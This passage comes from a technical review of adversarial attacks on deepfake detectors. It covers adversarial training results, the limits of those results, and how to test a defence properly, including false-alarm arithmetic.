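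Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker who expects median filtering and could include it among the transformations in EOT, so that the detector's score stays low both before and after filtering. They acknowledge that a perturbation designed around EFFORT might get past both the detector and the test.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. With θ for the detector's weights and y for the correct label, it solves

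minimise over θ: E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here a high loss means a wrong answer. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run a gradient-sign attack of a few steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

Adversarial training requires recomputing the attack as the weights change, so with four steps per attack, it takes about five times as much computation as ordinary training. It has a better record than transforming the input. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found it to be among the few defences they could not break beyond what its inventors had reported. It kept 47% accuracy on small photographs at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They caution that it is difficult to apply to large image collections and gives limited protection against other kinds of distortion.

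Serrano and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation on five deepfake detectors. They computed perturbations on the original detectors, then trained new ones from scratch on 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The next table gives the share of attacked images misclassified, averaged over the PGD, FGSM and FPBA attacks. "Same" means the attack was computed on the original detector of the same design.

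| Perturbed training images | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, different | Celeb-DF, same | Celeb-DF, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, same design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, same design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

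On FaceForensics++, training on perturbations from several designs helped most against attacks from a different detector. On Celeb-DF, whose fakes the detectors had never trained on, it did almost nothing, and most versions made results slightly worse. The best Celeb-DF result against attacks from a different detector was 48.9%, after training on FPBA perturbations from several designs. Accuracy on clean images did not fall, with the average AUC staying above 94% on FaceForensics++ and rising by two or three points on Celeb-DF.

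These success rates, too, may include the detectors' own errors. Serrano and colleagues also report a "mitigation rate", the relative fall in attack success. For PGD training, it shows a 10.2% improvement in the last column, even though the success rate there rose by four points. This is probably because the mitigation rate averages the relative changes for individual attacks and detectors.

Even the 1.1% does not measure white-box robustness, because all the test attacks were computed on the original detectors. An attacker with access to a retrained detector would compute a new perturbation on it, which the study did not test. Some of its results suggest that such an attack would do well. Against detectors trained on PGD perturbations, PGD succeeded on at most 0.3% of images, but FGSM, normally the weaker attack, succeeded on 7 to 43%, depending on the detector. A detector that resisted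 the iterative attack should also resist a single step of the same kind, so the detectors probably learned to recognise the patterns that a particular attack leaves. Similarly, when one attack was left out of training, it succeeded on 30 to 36% of images even in the easiest setting.

No known study has trained a deepfake detector on EOT perturbations or passed perturbed training videos through a real codec. In the adversarial training formula, EOT would replace the loss inside the maximum with its average over random transformations. With four attack steps and ten samples per step, each training image would require 40 extra forward and 40 extra backward passes through the network, and any encoding would add more computation.

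Training on real codecs helps detectors handle compression. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, detectors trained on H.264 video scored 7.48 AUC points higher on heavily compressed video than detectors trained on JPEG versions of the same frames with a matching average pixel error. This suggests that JPEG would also be a poor substitute for H.264 in adversarial training. The study also tested an "adversarial" loss meant to stop the detector's features from revealing how strongly a video was compressed, but it made no detectable difference. *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training* penalises a detector for giving different answers to clean and degraded copies of an image but, like the "adversarial" loss, does not expose the detector to attacks.

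### Testing a defence properly

Evaluators have to design the attack after the defence is finished. The attacker should know the whole system, including its random steps but not the individual draws, and should sample those steps afresh and find a usable gradient through any rounding. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner suggest two checks on the attack. A larger perturbation budget should raise its success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring the rate to 100%, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. If either check fails, the attack is too weak to show whether the defence works.

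For deepfake video, the evaluator should perturb the full video and re-encode it with a real codec at several settings and resolutions before the detector finds and resizes the faces. Real and fake videos need identical treatment. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a dataset in which the real images were JPEGs and the fakes were PNGs. Heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve one detector's AUROC by 0.022, but the improvement halved when all the images were first re-encoded the same way, and images from a single generator accounted for nearly all of the rest. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* avoids this problem by compressing real and generated videos with the same H.264 settings.

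Researchers should test transferred attacks from several source detectors, including some that resemble the target, and report the result for the most successful source alongside the average. When they compare two attacks or two defences, they should match the size of the perturbations, the number of gradient computations each attack uses, and the margin by which each perturbation fools its source detector.

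A test for perturbations also needs a false-alarm rate on genuine video compressed as platforms compress it, and AUROC does not provide one. If the scores of clean and perturbed images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 would mean catching only about 28% of perturbed images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because perturbed videos are presumably rare. Suppose one upload in a thousand is perturbed, and a test catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the rate Kim and colleagues' first version had on the least compressed images. It would flag about 74 genuine videos for every perturbed one it caught.
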